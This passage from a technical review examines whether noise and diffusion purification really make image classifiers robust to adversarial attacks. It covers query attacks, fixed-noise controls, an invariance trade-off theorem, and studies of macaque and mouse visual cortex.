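Some of the checks look good. Accuracy fell from 79.8 per cent after 10 attack steps to 76.1 per cent after 100. It was 81.8 per cent under Square Attack, so the gradient attacks were stronger than this black-box attack. But Square Attack is a poor check on a random model, as Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles show.

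Another black-box attack did show a sign of masking. Habibi and colleagues made perturbations for an ordinary ResNet50, without using the oscillator network, and these lowered the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.6 per cent. An attack with full access to the oscillator network should do at least as well. The network's robustness is therefore at most 70.6 per cent, slightly below the 71.3 per cent that the paper lists for the best earlier random defence. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower the accuracy further.

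Randomness does not seem to explain the result, because a version with fixed starting directions and slightly different training settings was still 76.8 per cent accurate under attack. Either the network suppresses small perturbations or something else in its design masks the gradients. The network was 82.6 per cent accurate on images with ordinary corruptions, 4 points below its clean accuracy, so it tolerates many changes that don't depend on gradients.

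However, the oscillator network's robustness disappeared when Habibi and colleagues let its arrows move in four dimensions instead of two. Clean accuracy rose to 92.1 per cent, but accuracy under attack fell to 0.03 per cent. They suggest that the extra freedom lets perturbations bypass the oscillators' tendency to align. Alternatively, the two-dimensional network may be almost as fragile, and the change may only have made the gradients useful to the attacker.

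An independent test could help separate these explanations. Testers could run the full AutoAttack, including Square Attack, on the version with fixed starting directions, where no noise would interfere. They could also make perturbations on the four-dimensional network, which gradient attacks can clearly break, and try them on the two-dimensional one. Raising the budget well above 8/255 would show whether accuracy falls to zero. Retraining the network several times would also be useful. The main result varied by less than a point across five trained networks, but the paper also lists two runs with apparently identical settings that had accuracies of 75.9 and 30.1 per cent under attack.

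### Attackers who can only query the model

Many models are available only through a service that returns labels or scores, so an attacker cannot compute gradients. A typical query attack makes a small random change to the image and keeps it if the correct class's score falls. Noise makes this comparison unreliable because the scores before and after the change come from different noise draws.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed how often the attacker makes the wrong choice. If the model is roughly linear over such small changes, their result amounts to

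P(wrong choice) = (1/π) · arctan(r).

Here r is the typical difference that noise alone causes between two scores, divided by the typical difference that the attacker's change causes. The error rate is 25 per cent when r is 1 and 40 per cent when r is 3. The error rate always stays below 50 per cent, so the attacker still makes progress on average, but more slowly. The attacker can also average several answers for each image. Averaging ten answers reduces r from 3 to 0.95 and the error rate from 40 to 24 per cent, but takes ten times as many queries.

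Nguyen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the hidden layers of trained networks without retraining them. They compared this with adding noise to the pixels, and chose noise levels that lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount, which is fairer than using equal variance. The table gives the results for VGG19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 queries by Square Attack. Both kinds of noise lowered its clean accuracy from 96.3 to 94.9 per cent.

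| Noise | One answer per image | Ten answers averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | – |
| On the pixels | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| In hidden layers | 58.4% | 23.1% |

Noise in the hidden layers gives substantial protection here, but averaging removes more than half of it, even with the same total number of queries. The advantage over pixel noise shown in the table does not hold for every model and attack. The two kinds of noise protected DeiT, a transformer, almost equally under the same attack. On VGG19, pixel noise did better against SignFlip, an attack that uses only the model's output labels, with 86.0 per cent accuracy compared with 76.5 for hidden-layer noise.

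This defence makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise leaves the network's average scores unchanged, so any image that fools the original network also fools the noisy one on average. The defence therefore offers little protection against an attacker who obtains the weights or can find perturbations on a similar network.

Noise combines well with adversarial training. In a small CIFAR-10 network against Square Attack with a limit of 1,000 queries, accuracy was 37.6 per cent with noise alone, 32.5 per cent with adversarial training alone and 77.8 per cent with both. Adversarial training makes successful perturbations rarer, and noise makes the remaining ones harder to find within the query limit.

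### Misleading scores without noise

A defence can also mislead query attackers without using noise. In October 2026, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues proposed such a method in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. It adjusts the probabilities a model returns so that attackers who follow the scores move away from the most harmful direction. It changes neither the predicted label nor the classifier itself. Averaging cannot remove the adjustment because it is the same every time.

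Square Attack had 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.4 per cent of images against an undefended ResNet-18. Its success rate fell to 80.5 per cent with noise on the pixels, 47.3 per cent with random scaling of the scores and 30.7 per cent with gradient confusion.

Javeri and colleagues also tested two attacks adapted to random defences on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. One averaged ten of the model's outputs for each image, and the other was designed to exploit patterns in the defence. The more successful attack fooled the model on 30.1 per cent of images with gradient confusion and 36.2 per cent with random scaling.

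This comparison overstates gradient confusion's lead over random scaling. Averaging is useless against a deterministic defence, since it uses ten queries to get the same answer. The ordinary ℓ∞ version of Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.8 per cent of images with this network, so the lead is probably closer to 2 points than 6.

The method also distorts the scores more than the random defences do, which matters to users who rely on the model's confidence. On ImageNet, it changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for pixel noise. The method does not change the labels, so it gives no protection against attacks that use only labels.

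### The patient attacker

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that randomness can also help an attacker. Suppose the attacker submits the same image repeatedly and needs the model to make only one mistake. If the model answers correctly with probability p on each try, the probability that it is right N times in a row is pᴺ. With a 5 per cent chance of an error on each try, the probability of at least one error in 50 independent tries is

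1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A deterministic model gives the same answer all 50 times, so repetition doesn't help the attacker. If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of images at the first try, its error rate stays the same after 50 tries.

The difference is this large only if the random model's errors are spread evenly over the images. If the model were always wrong on the same 5 per cent of images and always right on the rest, repetition would not help either. Real models fall between these two cases.

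Lucas and colleagues measured the effect for randomized smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. Their attacker only resubmitted the images, without perturbing them. As the number of tries grew, the random model became less accurate than a version that reused the same noise every time. This happened even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies, although votes over more copies vary less between tries.

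The argument applies when one mistake is enough and failed attempts have few consequences, as when someone tries to get a banned picture past an upload filter. The measured robustness of a random model also depends heavily on how a successful attack is defined. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the model's average answer, and Athalye and colleagues' strictest test required ten errors in ten tries. Under that test, a model that misclassifies an image nine times out of ten would count as robust 65 per cent of the time, even though an attacker who needs only one error would usually succeed on the first try.

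Removing the randomness weakens some defences. Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise in three defences and attacked them with PGD. Smoothing remained about as robust when it took votes over at least five copies, as did a defence that cleans the image with an energy-based model. The accuracy of DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator, fell from 88 to 67 per cent. Smoothing with fixed noise also loses its mathematical guarantee, because an attacker who knows the noise can design a perturbation for those particular noisy copies.

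## What robustness remains when the randomness is neutralised

Researchers have used two controls to test how much of a randomised model's accuracy under attack depends on the randomness, which a stronger attack cannot show even if it lowers that accuracy. One is to train the network until the noise no longer changes its answers, and the other is to hold the noise fixed during both the attack and the test. Each control removes much of the apparent robustness of defences that randomise the image. What survives seems to come from what the trained layers have learned, as it does in VOneNet.

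### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

A model is invariant to the noise if it gives the same answer with any noise draw as without noise. Noise added at inference cannot protect such a model, because an attack on the noiseless version works just as well on the noisy one. Yet designers train models on noisy images to make them more invariant, since accuracy on ordinary images would otherwise be too low. Gao and colleagues argue that this creates a trade-off, because the training that makes a random defence accurate also removes its protection.

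They illustrate the trade-off with inputs that consist of a single number. There are two equally common classes, −1 and +1, and the numbers in each class follow a normal distribution whose mean is the class label and whose standard deviation is 1. The best classifier answers +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The attacker can move each number by up to ε. The defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a mean of 1, because random changes to an image often shift it in a systematic way too. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the example has four stages:

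1. **No noise.** The classifier is right on Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of inputs. Under attack, it stays right only on those that lie more than 0.5 inside the correct side, which is Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent.
2. **Noise without retraining.** The noise moves both classes up by 1 and doubles their variance, but the boundary stays at 0. The classifier is now right on 92 per cent of class +1 and only half of class −1.
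3. **Noise with retraining.** The boundary moves to 1, halfway between the shifted classes.
4. **Majority vote.** Over many draws the noise cancels out, and the classifier behaves as it did in the first stage.

| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise without retraining | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise with retraining | 76% | 64% | 84% |
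| Majority vote | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack (the last column). Noise raises this share, but by less as the classifier becomes more accurate. The share rises only because noise makes the classifier get many vulnerable inputs wrong before the attack, which removes them from the count. Across all inputs, noise lowers accuracy under attack from 69 to 61 per cent, and retraining recovers only 3 of those 8 points.

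Noise therefore never increases the number of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack at this budget, or at any other budget up to 1. After retraining, accuracy under attack is Φ((1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²)), which noise lowers when ε is below 1 and raises when ε is above 1. At ε = 1.5, noise raises it from 31 to 36 per cent, because the attack has pushed accuracy below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing and noise makes the classifier's answers more random.

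### What the theorem proves

Gao and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. They write the noisy classifier as the sign of x + θ − k, where θ is the noise and k is the boundary, and define invariance as the probability that this classifier agrees with the noiseless one. The theorem states that the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correctly classified under the attack strictly falls as the classifier recovers its accuracy by becoming more invariant.

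The proof assumes that the defence only adds noise to the input, that the classifier becomes more invariant only by moving its boundary, that the majority vote comes after this retraining and uses many draws, and that σ and ε both equal 1.

The last assumption makes the result weaker than it sounds. When ε = 1, exactly half of all inputs are classified correctly under attack, wherever the boundary lies and whether or not there is a vote. The share of correctly classified inputs that remain correct under attack is therefore one half divided by the accuracy without attack. This share falls from 70 per cent with noise to 66 per cent after retraining and 59 per cent after the vote, but only because accuracy without attack rises. In the setting of the proof, a more invariant classifier is equally accurate under attack and more accurate without it.

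The example also leaves out two of the three ways noise could help a real network. In one dimension, the attacker always knows which way to push, so noise cannot mislead the attacker. The classifier has only the position of its boundary to learn, so training noise cannot give it better features. The theorem covers the case where noise can only blur the input to a simple classifier, for which randomized smoothing adds no protection either.

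If a network trained with noise becomes invariant to it, noise at inference adds no robustness. But the trained network may still be more robust than the one it replaced.

### Fine-tuning on noisy images

To test the trade-off on real images, Gao and colleagues used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a ResNet-34 that was 96.9 per cent accurate on it. One defence applied up to six random changes in random order, such as blurring, swirling and rounding the pixel values. It was a reduced version of BaRT, which has 25 such changes. The other defence added Gaussian noise to the pixels. Both classified each image by majority vote over 500 random draws. Gao and colleagues attacked each defence with 200 steps of AutoPGD, with perturbations of up to 8/255, first using the original network and then after fine-tuning it on images altered by the defence.

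Fine-tuning raised the BaRT network's accuracy on unattacked images above 90 per cent, but the attack then succeeded almost every time. The network lost much of its resistance before it regained most of its accuracy, so stopping the fine-tuning early would not have solved the problem. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked much more often afterwards.

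These attacks did not average gradients. Gao and colleagues considered this acceptable because they used the same attack before and after, but fine-tuning may also have made the gradients less noisy and so improved the attack. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 avoids most of this problem by averaging 20 gradients at each of 100 steps. It used targeted attacks at 8/255 on networks with Gaussian noise on the pixels:

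| σ | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The attack succeeds more often after fine-tuning at every noise level, but the original networks classified few images correctly even without an attack. At σ = 0.25 the original network was right on 14.7 per cent of images, when guessing would give 10 per cent, and it cannot have done better under attack. After fine-tuning, the attack failed on about 70 per cent of images, so the network probably classified far more images correctly under this attack than before. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, would lower both networks' accuracy further.

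In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a shorter account of the same work, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attribute the robustness of such defences to the errors that randomness introduces. This fits the networks before fine-tuning but explains less about them afterwards, when they resisted most targeted attacks and remained fairly accurate. The CIFAR-10 experiment has no ordinary network for comparison, so it cannot show how much training with noise contributed to their robustness.

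Another observation suggests that training with noise did contribute to the remaining robustness. Perturbations made against networks trained with stronger noise looked smoother, even when the attack used a single gradient per step. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that training removed the protection that random gradients would have given. But Bishop's analysis of training noise also predicts smoother gradients.

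### Defences with too little randomness

Many random defences do not need such a careful control, because their randomness barely affects an ordinary attack. In earlier tests, attacks with gradient averaging had completely defeated five defences. Gao and colleagues repeated these tests with one gradient per step and, in most cases, a smaller step size.

| Defence | Gradients per image with averaging | Gradients per image without | Success without averaging |
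|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over random crops | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Units that keep only the largest activities | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The fourth defence is deterministic. Its output jumps as the image changes, so earlier testers averaged gradients over random points near the image to smooth out the jumps.

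Plain PGD works here, as in the random-rotation test, because its many small steps average out the noise, but it becomes less efficient as the noise grows. On ImageNet, with Gaussian pixel noise of σ = 0.5 and 1,000 gradients per image, targeted attacks succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time without averaging and 40.3 per cent when each step averaged ten gradients. Averaging also lowered VOneNet's accuracy under attack, so its noise also seems strong enough to make plain PGD less efficient.

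For some small networks, an attacker can compute the average over the noise exactly. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) does this for a handwritten-digit classifier with noise in its first layer.

The attack in *May the Noise be with you* follows the gradient of a formula for the expected loss, so it doesn't need to sample the noise. A single step of this attack made a network with first-layer inference noise at σ = 0.6 almost as easy to fool as an unprotected one.

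### Diffusion purification

The second control, holding the noise fixed, has had its most detailed tests on diffusion purification. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise. It normally starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image appears. Purification uses only the last part of this process, in three steps:

1. The defence mixes the image x₀ with Gaussian noise n to give √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · n. The number a starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the noise builds up. The defence usually stops a tenth of the way through the steps that lead to pure noise.
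2. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step. The standard method, DDPM, also adds a little fresh noise at each step, while a variant called DDIM does not.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Gao and colleagues saw purification with a diffusion model as another case of their trade-off, in which adding noise makes the classifier less invariant and denoising makes it invariant again. They doubted the usual explanation, that the noise masks the adversarial perturbation and the diffusion model then restores a clean image. They could not finish their tests, because attacking just eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours.

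### Attackers who know the noise

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* measured how much the defence depends on keeping its random numbers secret. The attacks used 20 PGD steps with ten gradients per step, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifier had zero accuracy without purification. With DDPM purification, it was 85.9 per cent accurate on clean images and had these accuracies under attack:

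| Noise that the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Noise added to the image | 45.4% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

With DDIM, which adds no noise during denoising, an attacker who knew the noise added to the image could remove almost all the robustness. The study concludes that purification protects mainly by steering attackers away from the most damaging direction, and that it is poor at removing perturbations.

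In another test, the attacker knew 128 possible sets of noise and averaged the gradient over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one made for a single known set. No single direction seems to work well against every set, so some protection remains even when the attacker knows all the possible sets.

The figure of 47.3 per cent overstated the robustness, since it fell to 41.0 per cent when the attack used 200 steps and 20 gradients per step. Even a perfect averaged attack might not bring it down to 16.8 per cent, because an attacker who knows the exact noise draw is stronger than the usual white-box attacker. That knowledge also removes any real protection that comes from noise hiding the perturbation, so the gap between the averaged-attack figure and 16.8 per cent does not measure gradient masking alone.

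### How much survives with fixed noise

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test on two datasets. They also made perturbations for one fixed draw and tried them on another.

| Noise in the attack and the test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise, one gradient per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Fresh noise, averaged gradients | 59.3% | 59.0% |
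| The same fixed noise | 23.7% | 29.5% |
| Two different fixed draws | 77.4% | 66.3% |

Accuracy without an attack was about 86 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 68 per cent on ImageNet, so perturbations made for a different random draw did little harm. The ImageNet attacks used an approximation of the purifier's gradient. *FlowPure* (2025), a study of a related kind of purifier, describes attacks that use this approximation as weaker than attacks with exact gradients, so the ImageNet results may overstate robustness.

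The directions of the perturbations explain most of this pattern. Perturbations made for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, or an angle of about 85 degrees. Averaging raised the correlation with the best perturbation for the test draw to 0.17, or about 80 degrees. Liu and Wei propose that a perturbation succeeds when its component along the most damaging direction is long enough. At a correlation of 0.17, that component is only a sixth of the perturbation's length.

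Their data fit this account, but none of their attacks had a correlation between about 0.2 and 1, so the account is untested there. It also covers only one damaging direction at a time, and an averaged attack may succeed by finding others.

In an earlier test, by contrast, DiffPure kept 67 per cent accuracy when Lucas and colleagues fixed its noise, so they concluded that most of its robustness came from the denoising. Their attack was probably too weak. DiffPure was as robust with three fixed noise patterns in rotation as with fresh noise, even though an attacker could have targeted all three at once. They also used the defence's published code, and Liu and Wei cite later work that used full gradients to lower DiffPure's original CIFAR-10 result from 70.6 to 46.8 per cent. The models differ, but the lower fixed-noise figures of 16.8 and 23.7 per cent are more credible.

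### Robustness from compression

Even these lower figures are well above zero, and randomness cannot account for them because the noise is fixed. Liu and Wei first showed that the remaining robustness does not come from purification moving attacked images back towards the originals. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average ℓ2 distance between attacked and clean images from 1.08 to 3.64. This movement depends mostly on the noise draw and very little on the perturbation.

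Purification brings nearby images closer to one another when the noise is held fixed. Liu and Wei purified many slightly different versions of an image with the same noise, and the typical distance from their centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24, although the group as a whole moved to a new place. When they used fresh noise for each version, the distance grew to 3.28.

They call the ratio of the lengths after and before purification the compression rate:

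‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where f is the purifier with its noise fixed. At a rate of 0.23, a perturbation of 8/255 reaches the classifier at about the strength of 1.8/255. If the classifier can withstand that on some images, the whole system withstands 8/255 on roughly the same share. Liu and Wei used this reasoning to predict the accuracy of three purifiers from the compression of random perturbations and the strength of attack that the classifier alone could withstand:

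| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 0.28 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| DDPM | 0.23 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the initial noise | 0.20 | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The predictions are good for two purifiers and too high for the third. One reason for the overestimate may be that attackers can look for perturbations that the purifier compresses less than random ones. The third row also shows that this kind of robustness doesn't require the initial noise, since the purifier without it did best.

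The compression comes from the diffusion model's training, which teaches it to move unlikely images towards more likely ones. Liu and Wei show the effect with Gaussian data. If each step moves points up the gradient of the log probability with a small step size h, the difference between two points along a direction with variance s² is multiplied by 1 − h/s². After 20 steps with h = 0.001, the difference keeps 12 per cent of its length if the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, and 98 per cent if it is 1. The purifier therefore shrinks changes most when they are rare in natural images.

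Purifiers without randomness should be easier to test, but they have not yet solved the problem of adversarial examples. In *FlowPure*, the deterministic versions did worse than the random ones against attackers who knew the whole system, and the paper concludes that none of the purifiers it tested is practically useful in that setting. *PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes another deterministic purifier and gives the attacker its random seed. It reports better robustness than earlier purifiers, but its white-box attack uses the same approximate gradients that *FlowPure* describes as weak.

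### Comparison with VOneNet

VOneNet kept more than half of its improvement when Dapello and colleagues switched its noise off. The purification studies attribute most of the robustness to randomness, but their results differ less from VOneNet's than that conclusion suggests. An undefended classifier has roughly zero accuracy at the attack budgets in those studies, so the accuracy with fixed noise can be compared directly with the accuracy under averaged attacks. On CIFAR-10, purification kept 36 per cent of its improvement in one study and 40 per cent in the other. On ImageNet it kept 50 per cent, although the weaker attack makes that figure less certain.

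Different perturbation budgets could explain the remaining difference. Dapello and colleagues tested ImageNet perturbations of at most 1/255, while Liu and Wei used 4/255, where even a VOneNet with its noise on has almost no accuracy. A purifier that shrinks perturbations to a quarter of their length would protect many more images at 1/255 than at 4/255. Testing both defences over the same range of budgets would show whether VOneNet depends less on its randomness.

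The defences also add their noise in different places. Purification randomly alters the image itself and can produce a visibly different picture. VOneNet adds independent noise to many features, so its back end can average much of it away. This may be why averaging gradients lowered VOneNet's accuracy at 1/255 by only 6 points, compared with almost 13 for DDPM purification on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the budgets and datasets differ.

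In both cases, the surviving robustness seems to come from layers that learned to cope with noise. VOneNet's back end was trained on noisy features, and the same design was much less robust without that training. In diffusion purification, the classifier was trained normally, but the diffusion model learned to remove noise, which makes it shrink perturbations. Bishop's penalty on steep slopes also favours networks that shrink perturbations.

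Further training can strengthen this part of the defence. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* fine-tuned the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations mixed with Gaussian noise. Accuracy rose from 47.3 to 51.5 per cent under the averaged attack, and also rose when the attacker knew all the noise.

These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' trade-off, under which inference noise should add less robustness as a network becomes more invariant. VOneNet lost just under half of its improvement without the noise, so its back end had probably become only partly invariant. The trade-off does not predict how robust the trained network is by itself. Omidi and colleagues provide a simpler case, in which the noise was present only during training. They started each low-voltage network from the same weights and random seed as its normal-voltage partner,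 and the low-voltage network was still more robust.

The two kinds of test are not quite equivalent, however. Switching VOneNet's noise off gives the back end cleaner features than it was trained on, while holding the noise fixed keeps the features as noisy as usual but lets the attacker tailor the attack to the exact draw. A test closer to the purification studies would fix the random numbers in the VOneBlock, still scale the noise with each unit's activity, and give the attacker those numbers. If the network then did much worse than with its noise switched off, the back end would have learned to resist perturbations of clean features but not of the noisy ones it normally receives.

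## Evidence from biological vision

VOneNet's designers took the idea of noisy features from the cortex, but a benefit in networks does not show that noise protects animals. Researchers have run adversarial attacks on neurons in macaque cortex, compared robust networks with neural recordings, and built detailed models of the visual cortex. The attacks and recordings did not vary the neurons' noise, so they test only indirectly whether noise protects animals. But they show that individual cortical neurons are easier to disturb than the robustness of vision would suggest.

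### Attacks on neurons in macaque cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Each site picks up several neighbouring neurons. Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so the team attacked a stand-in:

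1. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to predict the response of each site.
2. They used PGD on this model to find the perturbation that should change a site's response most.
3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each and counted the spikes.
4. They refitted the model to the new responses and repeated the attack the next day.

The experiment ran for six days. By the last day, the smallest perturbations had 2.7 times as much effect as on the second.

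The ℓ2 budgets ranged from 1 to 10. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image, these budgets change each colour value by 0.7/255 to 6.6/255. At a budget of 1, people comparing the perturbed images with the originals detected the difference 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

To compare neurons with network units, Guo and colleagues divided the average change in response by the standard deviation of the responses to different unperturbed images. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. At a budget of 10, images from a site's least preferred category drove it to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for its most preferred category.

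The comparison favours the neurons, because the team had full access to the networks it attacked but could attack the neurons only through an imperfect model. The neurons' true advantage over ResNet50 may therefore be less than tenfold, and they may be further behind the adversarially trained networks than the comparison suggests. Copying IT neurons one by one is unlikely to make a network more robust than adversarial training does.

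Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended the method to three macaques. They designed nearly imperceptible image changes that raised the activity of chosen IT sites and left the other recorded sites mostly unaffected. The typical shift was 2.7 times the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images.

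Noise in IT was too small to mask the largest of these shifts. One site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the perturbed images raised its average to 514. Over the team's 100-millisecond counting window, that is at least 22 more spikes than normal. If the counts were roughly Poisson, their standard deviation would be about 7.

Neither study measured what the same perturbations would do in a brain with less noise, so noise earlier in the pathway might still have weakened the attacks. The noise could not have distorted the gradients directly, because they came from a deterministic model, but it may have made that model less accurate.

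### Fragile neurons and robust perception

Guo and colleagues saw a paradox in their results, because primate vision seems robust but its neurons are easy to disturb. They suggested that either primate object recognition is less robust than it seems, or some unknown mechanism corrects the errors.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. A system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not, because later stages combine the responses of many neurons. If the monkey still recognised the objects, the result shows only that a few IT neurons do not determine the category the monkey perceives.

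Guo and colleagues recorded the monkey's neurons but did not ask it to identify the objects. To show that biology protects perception, an experiment would have to measure behaviour as well as neurons. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that people are not completely immune to adversarial examples.

### Robust networks and the match to V1

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) compared 40 networks with recordings from 166 macaque V1 neurons. Networks that predicted the neurons' responses better were also more accurate under adversarial attack (R = 0.77), which agrees with the correlation that led to VOneNet.

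They then looked for properties that might explain the link. One was the eigenspectrum, which describes how a population divides its activity between coarse and fine features of images. The analysis ranks independent patterns of activity by their variance, which in V1 falls roughly as

variance of pattern n ∝ n^(−α).

The hundredth pattern has a hundredth of the variance of the first when α is 1, and a tenth when α is 0.5. According to a theory from earlier work on mice, when α is below 1, so much of a population's activity encodes fine detail that a tiny change in the image can alter its responses without limit.

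In mouse and macaque V1, α was about 1 or slightly higher. It was well below 1 in the networks, though usually a little higher in a robust network than in an ordinary one of the same design. Across all 40 networks, α was only weakly related to accuracy under attack (R = 0.36), and this relationship depended on the regression method.

The other property was preferred spatial frequency, the fineness of the stripes to which a unit responds most. Many network units responded most to the finest stripes, but few V1 neurons did. Robust networks had fewer such units, and their similarity to V1 on this measure correlated moderately with accuracy under attack (R = 0.54).

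None of this evidence is specific to noise. Adversarial training and similar methods made the networks robust, and the measures of V1 used averaging or cross-validation to remove the variation between repeats. A network could therefore match V1 perfectly on all three measures without any noise, and VOneNet's match barely changed when its designers removed the noise.

Blurring can also make a network more robust to adversarial perturbations. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compared an AlexNet that has a VOneBlock to one that filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet.

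Whether robust networks resemble the visual cortex more closely also depends on how resemblance is measured. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* found that adversarial robustness was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well networks matched neurons on naturalistic images. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared the information that networks and neurons provide for telling objects apart, and found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to macaque V4 and IT than other networks were.

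Robust networks also classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that pairs of robust networks classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The average had to be 50 per cent, because exactly one network in each pair could match each choice, but the narrow range shows that none of the four was clearly more human-like. A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust networks, which matched people's choices on these images 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

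Training a network on noisy pictures can make it more human-like in at least one respect. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, trained a network on pictures with heavy visual noise. Its correlation with people's thresholds for recognising individual noisy pictures rose from 0.24 to 0.53, and its activity better matched activity in human visual areas. But the noise was in the pictures, not in the network, so the result is little evidence about the purpose of noise in neurons.

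### A detailed model of mouse V1

Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, studied a simulation of a patch of mouse V1 with 51,978 spiking neurons. Its five layers, mostly local connections and 111 neuron types come from anatomical and physiological data. The researchers trained the connection strengths on five visual tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and detecting changes between images.

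The model was 94.3 per cent accurate on average with noise based on recordings from mice, compared with about 42 per cent by chance. With ten times as much noise, it was still 84.5 per cent accurate. It also tolerated random pixel noise much better than convolutional networks did.

Chen and colleagues attribute their model's tolerance of noise to its layered structure and variety of neurons. Replacing the local connections with random ones made the model less tolerant, as did replacing the 111 types of neuron with two. They also found that the largest fluctuations in the trained model were mostly at right angles to the differences between stimuli, where they did little harm. The eigenspectrum was a less reliable explanation, because some of the less robust versions had higher values of α than the full model.

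Chen and colleagues' model shows that a V1-like circuit can work despite noise, but not that it benefits from noise. Training with realistic noise, weak noise or none led to almost the same accuracy, whereas VOneNet lost much of its robustness when its designers trained it without noise. Chen and colleagues tested random disturbances, not adversarial ones, and they drew the added noise independently for each neuron, which makes the noise easier to average out.

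### Robustness from neural recordings

Networks can also gain robustness from neural data without any noise in their activity. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) trained a small network to classify images while matching macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT at three of its stages. They then tested it on 19 kinds of ordinary image corruption.

The best of three matching methods significantly improved accuracy on four of the corruptions: contrast, saturation, fog and frost. When the researchers shuffled the neural responses so that they no longer belonged to the right images, accuracy with this method fell significantly on nine corruptions. The improvement therefore came partly from the content of the recordings, but it was modest, and another matching method brought no significant improvement.

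*Monkey upload* does not test adversarial attacks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks trained to match activity in seven areas of the human visual cortex. Matching later areas made the networks more robust to PGD attacks than matching V1 did. Networks trained to match random signals or shuffled responses did not gain as much robustness.

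These networks relied less on the finest details, so Shao and colleagues tested whether that shift was enough to explain their robustness. They trained other networks to favour coarse detail, which improved robustness only slightly even though it shifted the networks' reliance on detail much more. Favouring the middle range of detail that people use to recognise objects made the networks less robust. Something else in the cortical responses must account for most of the gain, and it cannot be injected noise because the method adds none.

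### Quiet periphery, noisy cortex

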